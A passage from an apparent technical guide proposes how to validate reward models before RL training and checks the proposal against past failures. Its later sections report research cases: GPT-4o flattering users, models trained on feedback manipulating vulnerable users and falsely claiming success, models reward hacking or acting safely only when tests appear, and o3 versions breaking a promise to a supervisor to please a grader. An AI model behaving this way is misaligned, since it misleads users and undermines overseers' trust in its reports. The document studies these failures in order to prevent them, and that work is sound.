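| Conditions that void the approval | Changes after which training must stop until the team repeats certain tests |

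The team should write down the context of use and all the thresholds before it has any results. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that companies follow the same order for AI models used in drug applications and report any departures from the plan.

Oberkampf and Trucano write that when a simulation disagrees with an experiment, the analysts often retune the model, change its assumptions or blame the experimenters. A team with a deadline could similarly refit the reward model, redefine helpfulness or blame the pharmacists. Any of these might be justified, but a threshold set in advance makes the change visible.

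### Grading the evidence

Engineers at Sandia designed a scale for how thoroughly a team has examined a simulation. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) grades six elements of a project from 0 to 3: the model's geometry, its physics, verification of the code and of the numerical solution (graded separately), validation, and the treatment of uncertainty. At level 0, people rely on judgement alone. Level 1 requires some informal assessment, level 2 some formal assessment with peer review, and level 3 a formal assessment that independent reviewers have examined.

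The team grades the project as it stands, separately decides what level the application requires, and compares the two to see where to spend the remaining money. In one of the Sandia examples, code verification meets its required level of 1, but the treatment of uncertainty is at level 0 and should be at level 3.

The validation score can be at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, because a bug can distort any comparison with experiments. Oberkampf and colleagues also advise against averaging the six scores, because an average can hide the weakest one. If managers insist on a summary, they should see the lowest and highest scores as well as the average.

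The physics element does not transfer to reward models. A model based entirely on statistical fits gets level 0, so every reward model would score 0, and level 3 requires any extrapolation to rest on accepted physical principles. The adaptation below replaces this element with two direct sources of evidence about unfamiliar responses: the search for overrated responses and the pilot. Each column adds to the one before it.

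| Evidence | Low risk (level 1) | Medium risk (level 2) | High risk (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Tests of sign, input format and reloading | Recovery of a known rule | Someone outside the team repeats the tests |
| Referent | Trained raters, with measured agreement | Experts with sources check a sample | A check that does not depend on approval, such as an official record |
| Held-out agreement | Overall accuracy on the project's own prompts | Accuracy for each important behaviour | Accuracy for each prompt group, on the starting policy's responses |
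| Search | Paired audits of known biases | An automated search | A searcher as capable as the policy, tested with planted faults |
| Pilot | A short run, with the team reading a sample | A staged run that experts judge | The actual starting policy, several random seeds, and the full KL distance to be approved |
| Review | A colleague | Someone outside the reward team | An independent reviewer who can block the run |

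For best-of-N selection, expert judgements of the selected answers can replace a pilot. Level 0 may be enough for an experiment whose policy the developer will delete. Under Sandia's cap, a team that has done no verification can't score above level 2 on agreement, so its reward can't qualify for a high-risk run, however accurate it looks.

When the rating is low, modest evidence can also be enough to approve a model for a limited use. In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) assessed a simulated patient for testing software that gradually reduces breathing support. The simulation would have medium influence because laboratory and clinical tests would also count, and the consequences of an error would be low because no patient would be involved. They recorded gaps, including too little variety among the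 patients in their data, and judged the model fit only for that preclinical use.

### Freezing the model and fixing the criteria

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) applies similar rules outside medicine, in a review of electricity-grid simulations. Grid operators need to predict how data centers will respond when the voltage dips. In July 2026, data centers in the eastern United States moved about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup power after a single fault on a power line. Cheerla examined 160 documents and found no successful test of a frozen model of a particular data center against a new, measured disturbance.

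In one study, a standard model's predicted current was wrong by 112 percent during a deep voltage dip. Adjusting the model separately for each event reduced that error to 9 percent. Cheerla counts this as fitting, because nobody tested the adjusted model on an event it had not been fitted to.

Cheerla proposes eight gates, which are questions to ask about any claim based on a model. The answers determine which of four labels the claim receives. The last column of the table adapts the gates to rewards.

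| Gates | Label if the claim fails | Example of a failure for a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Is the context of use stated? Can readers trace the evidence to its source? | Held: not usable until the evidence exists | Nobody recorded which reward model produced the benchmark score |
| Did someone measure the right quantity? Did they test the same object that the claim is about? | Narrowed to what they tested | The team tested the helpfulness score, but the policy will train on a weighted total |
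| Was the model frozen? Did it face new data? Is the uncertainty stated? Did the acceptance criterion come first? | Conditional, with the open questions listed | The team refitted the reward model after seeing the test results |

A claim that passes all eight gates is "released" for its stated use. A claim is "held" if the only measurements contradict it. "Narrowed" is probably the most useful label for a reward team, because it allows a smaller run after a partial success. Cheerla presents the gates as a proposal, not a validated standard, and the protocol described here is also a proposal.

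### Completing the medicines example

The search described earlier found that the reward model still overrated confident guesses about drug interactions after a repair. Suppose the team therefore removes interaction questions from training. It also removes Spanish, because pharmacists have judged only English answers, and runs a pilot that stops at 6 nats. **All the thresholds and results below are invented.**

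| Test | Threshold, set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A correct dose scores above a wrong one | At least 97% of 1,000 pairs | 98% |
| Admitted uncertainty scores above a confident guess | At least 90% of 400 pairs | 92% without interaction questions |
| Search after repairs | At most 5 confirmed finds of any type in 5,000 attempts | False citations: 4; guesses about interactions: 48 |
| Pharmacists prefer the pilot policy to the reference policy | Lower end of the 95% range above 52% | 55% of 2,400 comparisons |
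| Severe failures by the pilot policy | None in 3,000 responses | None |

The margin of error for the win rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2400}} \approx 0.02$$

so the true rate is probably between 53 and 57 percent, which meets the threshold. This calculation assumes 2,400 independent comparisons, ideally with a different prompt for each. Suppose the team instead used 300 prompts with eight comparisons each, and that results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3. The effective sample would be $2400/(1 + 7 \times 0.3)$, or about 770. The margin would grow to 3.5 points, the lower end would fall to 51.5 percent, and the same 55 percent would fail. Six pilot stages with 400 comparisons each wouldn't be enough either, because each stage tests a different policy.

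For severe failures, such as a dangerous dose, the chance of a clean sample at a true rate of 0.1 percent is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

This gives the same 95 percent limit as the earlier sample of 3,000 responses. The limit holds only for this policy, these prompts, and failures that pharmacists can recognize. If they notice only 80 percent of severe failures, the limit rises to 0.125 percent, and the team needs about 3,750 responses to bring it back to 0.1 percent.

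Even a good policy, with one severe failure in 10,000 responses, would fail this test about a quarter of the time. The team could instead test about 4,750 responses and allow one failure, which supports the same limit, but it must choose this plan before seeing any results.

A limit of 0.1 percent also allows an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day to give nearly 100 dangerous answers daily. The threshold makes sense only because other checks follow training.

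The team can therefore approve a full run on the remaining English prompts, up to 6 nats. In the earlier false-citation example, a rare flaw came to dominate the policy's answers within 5.7 nats, so a clean test at 6 nats would provide little evidence about a policy at 10 nats.

### When the evidence conflicts

The medicines reward model fails on drug interactions and passes elsewhere, so the team can exclude interaction prompts. Deciding is harder when tests disagree about the same prompts. A reasonable rule is that the reward model must pass each required test separately, and that results from the pilot policy count for more than results from a benchmark.

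Lee and colleagues report a case where this rule matters. They trained two policies on a reward of 1 if the judge rated a response as probably safe and 0 otherwise. On a standard safety benchmark, the share of successful attacks fell from 29 percent to about 16 percent, so anyone relying on the benchmark would have accepted the reward. But the rate of harmful responses that the judge confidently rated safe rose by 1.5 percentage points in one policy and 1.7 in the other. When the reward was instead the same judge's probability that a response was safe, that rate fell in all 11 runs.

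The increase under the 1-or-0 reward was concentrated in medical prompts (5.2 points) and mental-health prompts (6.7 points). A second reference judge found no significant change on those prompts. In a run with a different reward judge, one reference again measured no change, while the other measured a rise in harmful responses from 0.95 to 2.01 percent. Most of the disputed responses began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Averaging the two references would have hidden the disagreement, so someone should read the responses when the references disagree.

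The team may read the responses and still be unable to tell whether the fault is real. In one case, two people labelled responses that one reference had flagged and the reward judge had confidently passed. The two often disagreed, and only 13 percent of the responses were harmful according to their final labels. In such cases, the safer decision is to leave those prompts out.

People who read the responses may also notice problems that no test measures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends recording every response and auditing the policy's behaviour as well as its score. Suppose a pharmacist notices that the pilot policy now opens nearly every answer with reassurance, even when the user should see a doctor. No threshold covers this, and the win rate may have risen because of it.

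Such a warning should be enough to block the run if the reader can describe the pattern and show several examples. The team then has to measure how common the pattern is and whether it does harm, and the reviewer decides whether to lift the block. Some warnings will be false alarms, but counting a pattern in 200 responses takes only a day or two. If readers can't block a run, the team can always dismiss a warning by citing numbers that measure something else.

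### Who should decide?

Sandia's engineers want people who know an element in detail to grade it, and they require independent review at the highest level. For level 2, their report's summary calls for external reviewers, but the main text accepts internal ones. The team that built a reward model should fill in the document, and someone else should make the decision.

The reviewer should approve the thresholds before testing begins, choose some of the test prompts and have access to the raw responses. The reviewer's pay and promotion should not depend on the run going ahead. For a high-risk use, the reviewer should come from outside the organization or report to someone above the project's leader. If senior managers overrule the reviewer, they should sign the decision and give their reasons in the document.

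The reviewer can also do more than approve or reject a reward. The FDA lists five possible responses to insufficient evidence, and each has a counterpart for rewards. The developer can give the reward less influence, collect more data or test more rigorously, add safeguards, build a different kind of reward, or narrow or abandon the intended use.

### What voids an approval?

An approval covers one combination of reward, policy, prompts and training method. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that rubrics, judge instructions, thresholds and the rule for combining scores are all part of the reward function, so a developer should keep a version history of them too. The table lists suggested tests to repeat after each change.

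| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Refitted or replaced reward model | All the tests |
| New rubric, judge instructions or input format | Verification, agreement, search and pilot |
| Changed weights, or an added reward | Combination test, search against the total reward, and pilot |
| New starting policy | Agreement on its responses, search and pilot |
| New prompts or languages | Referent, agreement, search and pilot for those prompts |
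| Larger KL budget, longer run or more responses per prompt | Pilot |
| Weaker checks after training | Risk rating, then any extra tests it requires |
| New kind of fault during training or use | Search for that fault, then a new decision |

Some changes happen without the team's involvement. Data centers have changed their protection settings after grid disturbances, so a model fitted before the change no longer describes the installed equipment. A developer who pays to use another company's model as a judge faces the same risk when that company releases a new version.

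Lee and colleagues' judge changed version during their study, so they rescored 4,324 responses with the new version, for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98 percent of items in every dataset. The new version still confidently passed 29 harmful responses in one test set, compared with 30 before. Reapplying their rule for setting the confidence threshold would have lowered the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two items. They kept 0.93 because it still met the accuracy requirement.

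### Is the protocol worth the cost?

Expert time is the main expense. Suppose a pharmacist needs 8 minutes for each comparison and 5 minutes to check a single answer. The 2,400 comparisons then take 320 hours. If the pharmacists also look for severe failures while comparing, they need to check only 600 more answers to reach 3,000, which takes another 50 hours. The total of 370 hours is about nine weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting the search or the earlier pilot stages.

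Developers often replace this work with automated checks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout a training run infeasible. Its researchers instead used an automated judge and checked it by hand at 24 randomly chosen steps. The judge's scores differed from the researchers' by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of that size could hide a small decline in quality, especially if the judge always errs in the same direction.

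*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), a report on a model that writes long-term memories, describes careful automated tests of its reward data. One checks that the judge gives full marks to a correct answer and its paraphrase, some marks to a partial answer, and none to a wrong answer. The report leaves a random human audit to future work. Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in robotics, where researchers had least often established the credibility of the signals that were easiest to obtain.

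Nine weeks of a pharmacist's time is reasonable for validating a reward model that will shape medical advice, but it would be absurd for one that improves the layout of slides. A small team without access to experts may have to choose a less risky use.

### Could a completed form mislead people?

A long, signed document may convince managers that a reward is safe when it shows only that the team followed a procedure. Sandia's engineers saw this mistake with their own scoring scale. A project could raise its score just by finding out that the strength of its welds varied, which would leave its predictions unchanged, but users commonly took a higher score to mean that the predictions had become more accurate.

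Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, say the scores must come with a discussion of the evidence. For a reward model, the equivalent is to list the known gaps next to the decision and word the approval as a limited claim, such as "English questions without interactions, up to 6 nats". This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. No experiment seems to have compared training runs that followed such a protocol with runs that didn't, so the case for it still rests on argument.

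### Will the thresholds become targets?

A team that knows the thresholds can keep adjusting the reward until it passes. Suppose that every policy it produces has a severe failure rate of exactly 0.1 percent. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test with 3,000 responses. After ten attempts with fresh samples, the chance that at least one has passed is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The document should record every attempt, including the failures. If the team expects to make up to ten attempts, it can keep the overall chance of a false pass near 5 percent by requiring about 5,300 clean responses each time. The reviewer should also keep some test prompts secret and replace them after each use. Qualitative warnings also help, because a team can't tune a reward to satisfy an objection before someone raises it.

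### Do any rules require this evidence?

*Annex XI* (2024) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation covering the training process, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The required detail depends on the model's size and risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that sign the code of practice published by the European Commission (2025) also commit to keeping the documentation up to date.

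This is a duty to describe the target. A developer could apparently meet it by writing that the model learns to be helpful from a reward fitted to human preferences, without showing how well that reward matches human judgement. The FDA does ask for evidence that a model is credible in its guidance on AI, but that guidance is a nonbinding draft about drug applications.

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they concern internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to set standards for their controls in January, according to *White House says AI labs will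 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Those standards could include evidence about rewards, and the auditors could serve as independent reviewers. State laws, other countries' rules and companies' own safety frameworks may add requirements, so developers have to check which apply to each project.

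## Would these checks have caught failures that happened?

No one has yet tested the protocol in a live project, so past failures are the best available test of it. OpenAI has described two in detail: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a series of models that kept mentioning goblins. In both cases, a reward reinforced a habit the company did not want. Research on cheating, and on policies that side with their grader, raises a harder problem, because a policy can learn the wrong thing even when the reward is correct.

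### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

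An invented example shows how two changes can pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose a user's question contains a mistaken belief. The main reward scores an answer that corrects the user 1 point above one that agrees, while each of two new signals scores the agreeing answer 1.5 points higher. If the developer adds one new signal with a weight of 0.25, the correcting answer still wins:

$$0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 1.5 = +0.375$$

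With both new signals, the agreeing answer wins:

$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 1.5 - 0.25 \times 1.5 = -0.25$$

The combination test described earlier could have caught a reversal like this by using pairs of answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. It needs only a few hundred prompts in which the user is wrong, and it requires no training. It might still have missed part of the problem, since OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

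The problem was foreseeable. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification for its models had a section against it. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described a small language model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use when users wanted encouragement and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, it learned to target them and behaved well with the others.

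OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler asked what such a test would have shown if the company had run one. A standard test might have missed the problem, since Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard sycophancy tests. A pilot's average win rate could miss it too. If the new policy lost every comparison for 2 percent of users and tied on the rest, its win rate would fall only from 50 to 49 percent, which is within the margin of error for 2,400 comparisons. Detecting the problem would require reporting results for vulnerable users separately.

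The release tests also lacked an independent measure to check the reward against. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. Those users liked it, but the new reward had been trained on the same kind of rating. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people a week later whether the advice had helped would have been a more independent test.

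Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. Under the decision rules proposed earlier, a tester who could describe the pattern and show examples could have blocked the release. But the testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A follow-up that only counted exclamation marks, for example, would have missed the sycophancy.

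### Why the goblins were harder to find

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the reward for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with instructions to use language playfully. Investigators compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with those words higher.

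Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, it therefore used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

Ordinary validation would probably have passed this reward. OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" in an answer can be harmless or even charming. A person comparing two nerdy answers might reasonably prefer the one with the goblin, so the reward model would match the human preference. The fault appears only when the joke recurs across many answers, and a reward that scores one response at a time cannot penalize that. To catch it, raters would have to judge sets of answers together, such as 30 from the pilot policy alongside 30 from the reference policy.

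Developers already had reason to look for verbal tics, though not for goblins in particular. Researchers had asked why language models overuse words such as "delve". According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture or raw training data was responsible, and their tests were consistent with a role for human-feedback training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a follow-up that linked the overuse to human-feedback training more directly.

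| Check | Does someone have to know the word? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paired audit that adds a goblin to ordinary answers | Yes | A few dozen pairs |
| OpenAI's comparison of responses with and without the word | Yes | Many responses to each task |
| Comparison of every word's frequency before and after a pilot | No | A very large sample, and someone to judge the results |
| One person reading 200 pilot answers in a row | No | A habit common enough to notice |
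| Automated search for new kinds of bad behaviour | No | Instructions that count a harmless tic as a fault |

OpenAI detected ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin" because it knew to check for that word. After GPT-5.1's release, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent.

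Finding such a rise without knowing which word to look for takes a larger sample. Suppose one response in 10,000 originally mentions a goblin, and the rate then rises by 175 percent. A developer who already suspects the word needs about 47,000 responses from each version for an even chance of a statistically significant result. A developer who tests 50,000 words at once needs about 290,000 from each, because avoiding false alarms across so many words requires a stricter threshold. A program can generate and count the responses, so the larger sample mostly adds computing time.

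Interpreting the results is harder because training a model to be playful should change the frequency of many words, and a statistical test cannot show which changes are unwelcome. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends comparing a model's text with other writing for a similar purpose and audience. Even then, someone has to read the examples. OpenAI's investigators identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

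The repair was slow even after the word was known. The first increase in its use did not look especially alarming to OpenAI, and the company found the connection to Nerdy only months later, after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. Once someone had named the word, a paired audit of every reward in use could have revealed the cause sooner.

The habit also spread to prompts without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI applied the reward only when those instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them during training. A pilot that tested only Nerdy prompts would have missed this. Sampling the pilot policy on ordinary prompts as well would have been an easy precaution.

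Later training made the problem worse. Developers reuse model-written responses as training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

The protocol proposed here approves one training run but doesn't address how responses from that run can end up in other models' training data. Developers should record which datasets contain responses from policies trained against each reward, so that they can remove those responses if the reward turns out to be faulty. Mentions of goblins are mostly a nuisance, but false citations could spread in the same way.

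### When cheating spreads beyond the task

A model reward hacks when it earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Anthropic studied reward hacking in its production training in 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training.

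A search for exploits can find the original flaw. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a separate study of the same problem, used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A program could pass by exiting before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Any capable searcher should find both tricks. For comparison, the study also trained models that did not cheat, using a version of the environment with all its loopholes closed.

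But searching a reward for exploits does not predict how far the effects of cheating will spread. A developer might rate a faulty programming exercise as low risk because nobody will use the program. That rating is too low if learning to cheat on the exercise makes the model behave worse elsewhere. Developers should therefore rate a reward with a known exploit as riskier than its own task suggests, and include tests unrelated to that task in the pilot.

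Good task performance is little reassurance that a model hasn't learned a shortcut. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts such as overstating their confidence in an answer or behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, task performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

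Repairing the reward first looks safer than trying to limit the damage afterwards. *Shallow Beliefs* trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to keep reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment, but the models became misaligned anyway.

### Why a sound reward can still teach the wrong lesson

Even a perfect reward judges only the responses that a policy gives during training. Suppose policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ give the same responses, with the same probabilities, to every training prompt. Then for any reward $r$, including a perfect one,

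$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_1(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_2(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]$$

The policies may behave quite differently on other prompts, but no improvement to the reward can favour one over the other. Which one training produces depends on things like the starting model, training method and choice of prompts.

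In a well-known example, a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, even though the reward was correct every time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is named after cases like this, in which a system competently pursues an unwanted goal that worked well in training.

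*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which a language model generated responses under one prompt and was then trained on them under another. Azarbal, who worked on the experiment, reports that this could increase reward hacking even though every outcome in the training data was correctly labeled. The reasoning in the responses may help explain why. About 32 percent of the reasoning traces contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent identified a test as incorrect. The training method was unusual, so the experiment shows only that the effect is possible.

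The usual remedy is to add training cases in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, such as levels with the coin on the left. This may not work if the wrong goal is to score well with the grader. When the grader is accurate, a policy that aims for a high grade gives the same answers as one that does what the developer intended, on every added prompt. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training could even favour policies that reason about reward, because the same strategy works in all of the training cases.

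Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell the two kinds of policy apart. They trained two copies of a model on artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that graders reward one way of writing code while users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code the way their documents say graders reward, the model is following graders' preferences over users'.

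Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that did not include safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it used the tool anyway.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
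|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the main change was the fall to 9 percent. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, but this would not explain why the gap between the two copies grew during training.

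The result comes from one training run, and the tests mainly covered programming. The study did not vary the quality of the rewards, so it cannot show whether better ones would have prevented the change. Some evidence suggests they might help, since a different model trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preference much more than the original model did. On one coding feature, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 points. Removing exploits from a reward may reduce this problem without eliminating it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, warns that even with a perfect grader, a model might behave badly when nobody is grading it.

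A developer can add this test to a pilot, but it examines the policy rather than the reward. The early version of o3 sided with the grader much less than the late one, so the developer should repeat the test during the full run, even if the reward has passed every check.

### The danger of hindsight

Choosing the right check is much easier after reading an account of the failure. In an OpenAI project, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and searched the results for bad behaviour. They concluded in retrospect that the method would have caught "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1's release. The model had used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information.

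The researchers were less successful at forecasting how often the same behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4. They committed to a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses before looking at the real figures. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Their forecast was too low even though they knew which behaviour to look for, and OpenAI named it in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

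The method might not have caught the goblins either. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the search for new behaviours covered only misalignment. The method also could not be expected to measure behaviours that occurred less than once in 200,000 messages.

Hindsight also makes warnings look more reliable than they are. The testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o were right, but OpenAI has not published how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers are uneasy about 9 of those and 27 of the 90 good ones. Three-quarters of their warnings would then be false alarms. Investigating each warning could still be worthwhile if it takes a day or two, but permanently blocking every update that testers were uneasy about would be hard to justify.

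Published failures are also an unrepresentative sample. Millions of people could see the flattery and the goblins, so OpenAI had to explain them, but a slightly wrong dose in a fluent answer might attract no complaints. Counting only published cases makes human readers look better at finding faults than they are. It also leaves out faulty rewards that developers repaired before training, and rewards that would have failed these checks but caused no harm.

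A fair test would start before the outcomes are known. Several developers could register every reward they plan to use over a year, record which checks it passes, and have a reviewer predict what will go wrong. They would still do some low-risk runs with rewards that failed a check, because otherwise nobody could count the false alarms. At the end of the year they would publish the results for every reward, including those that caused no trouble.
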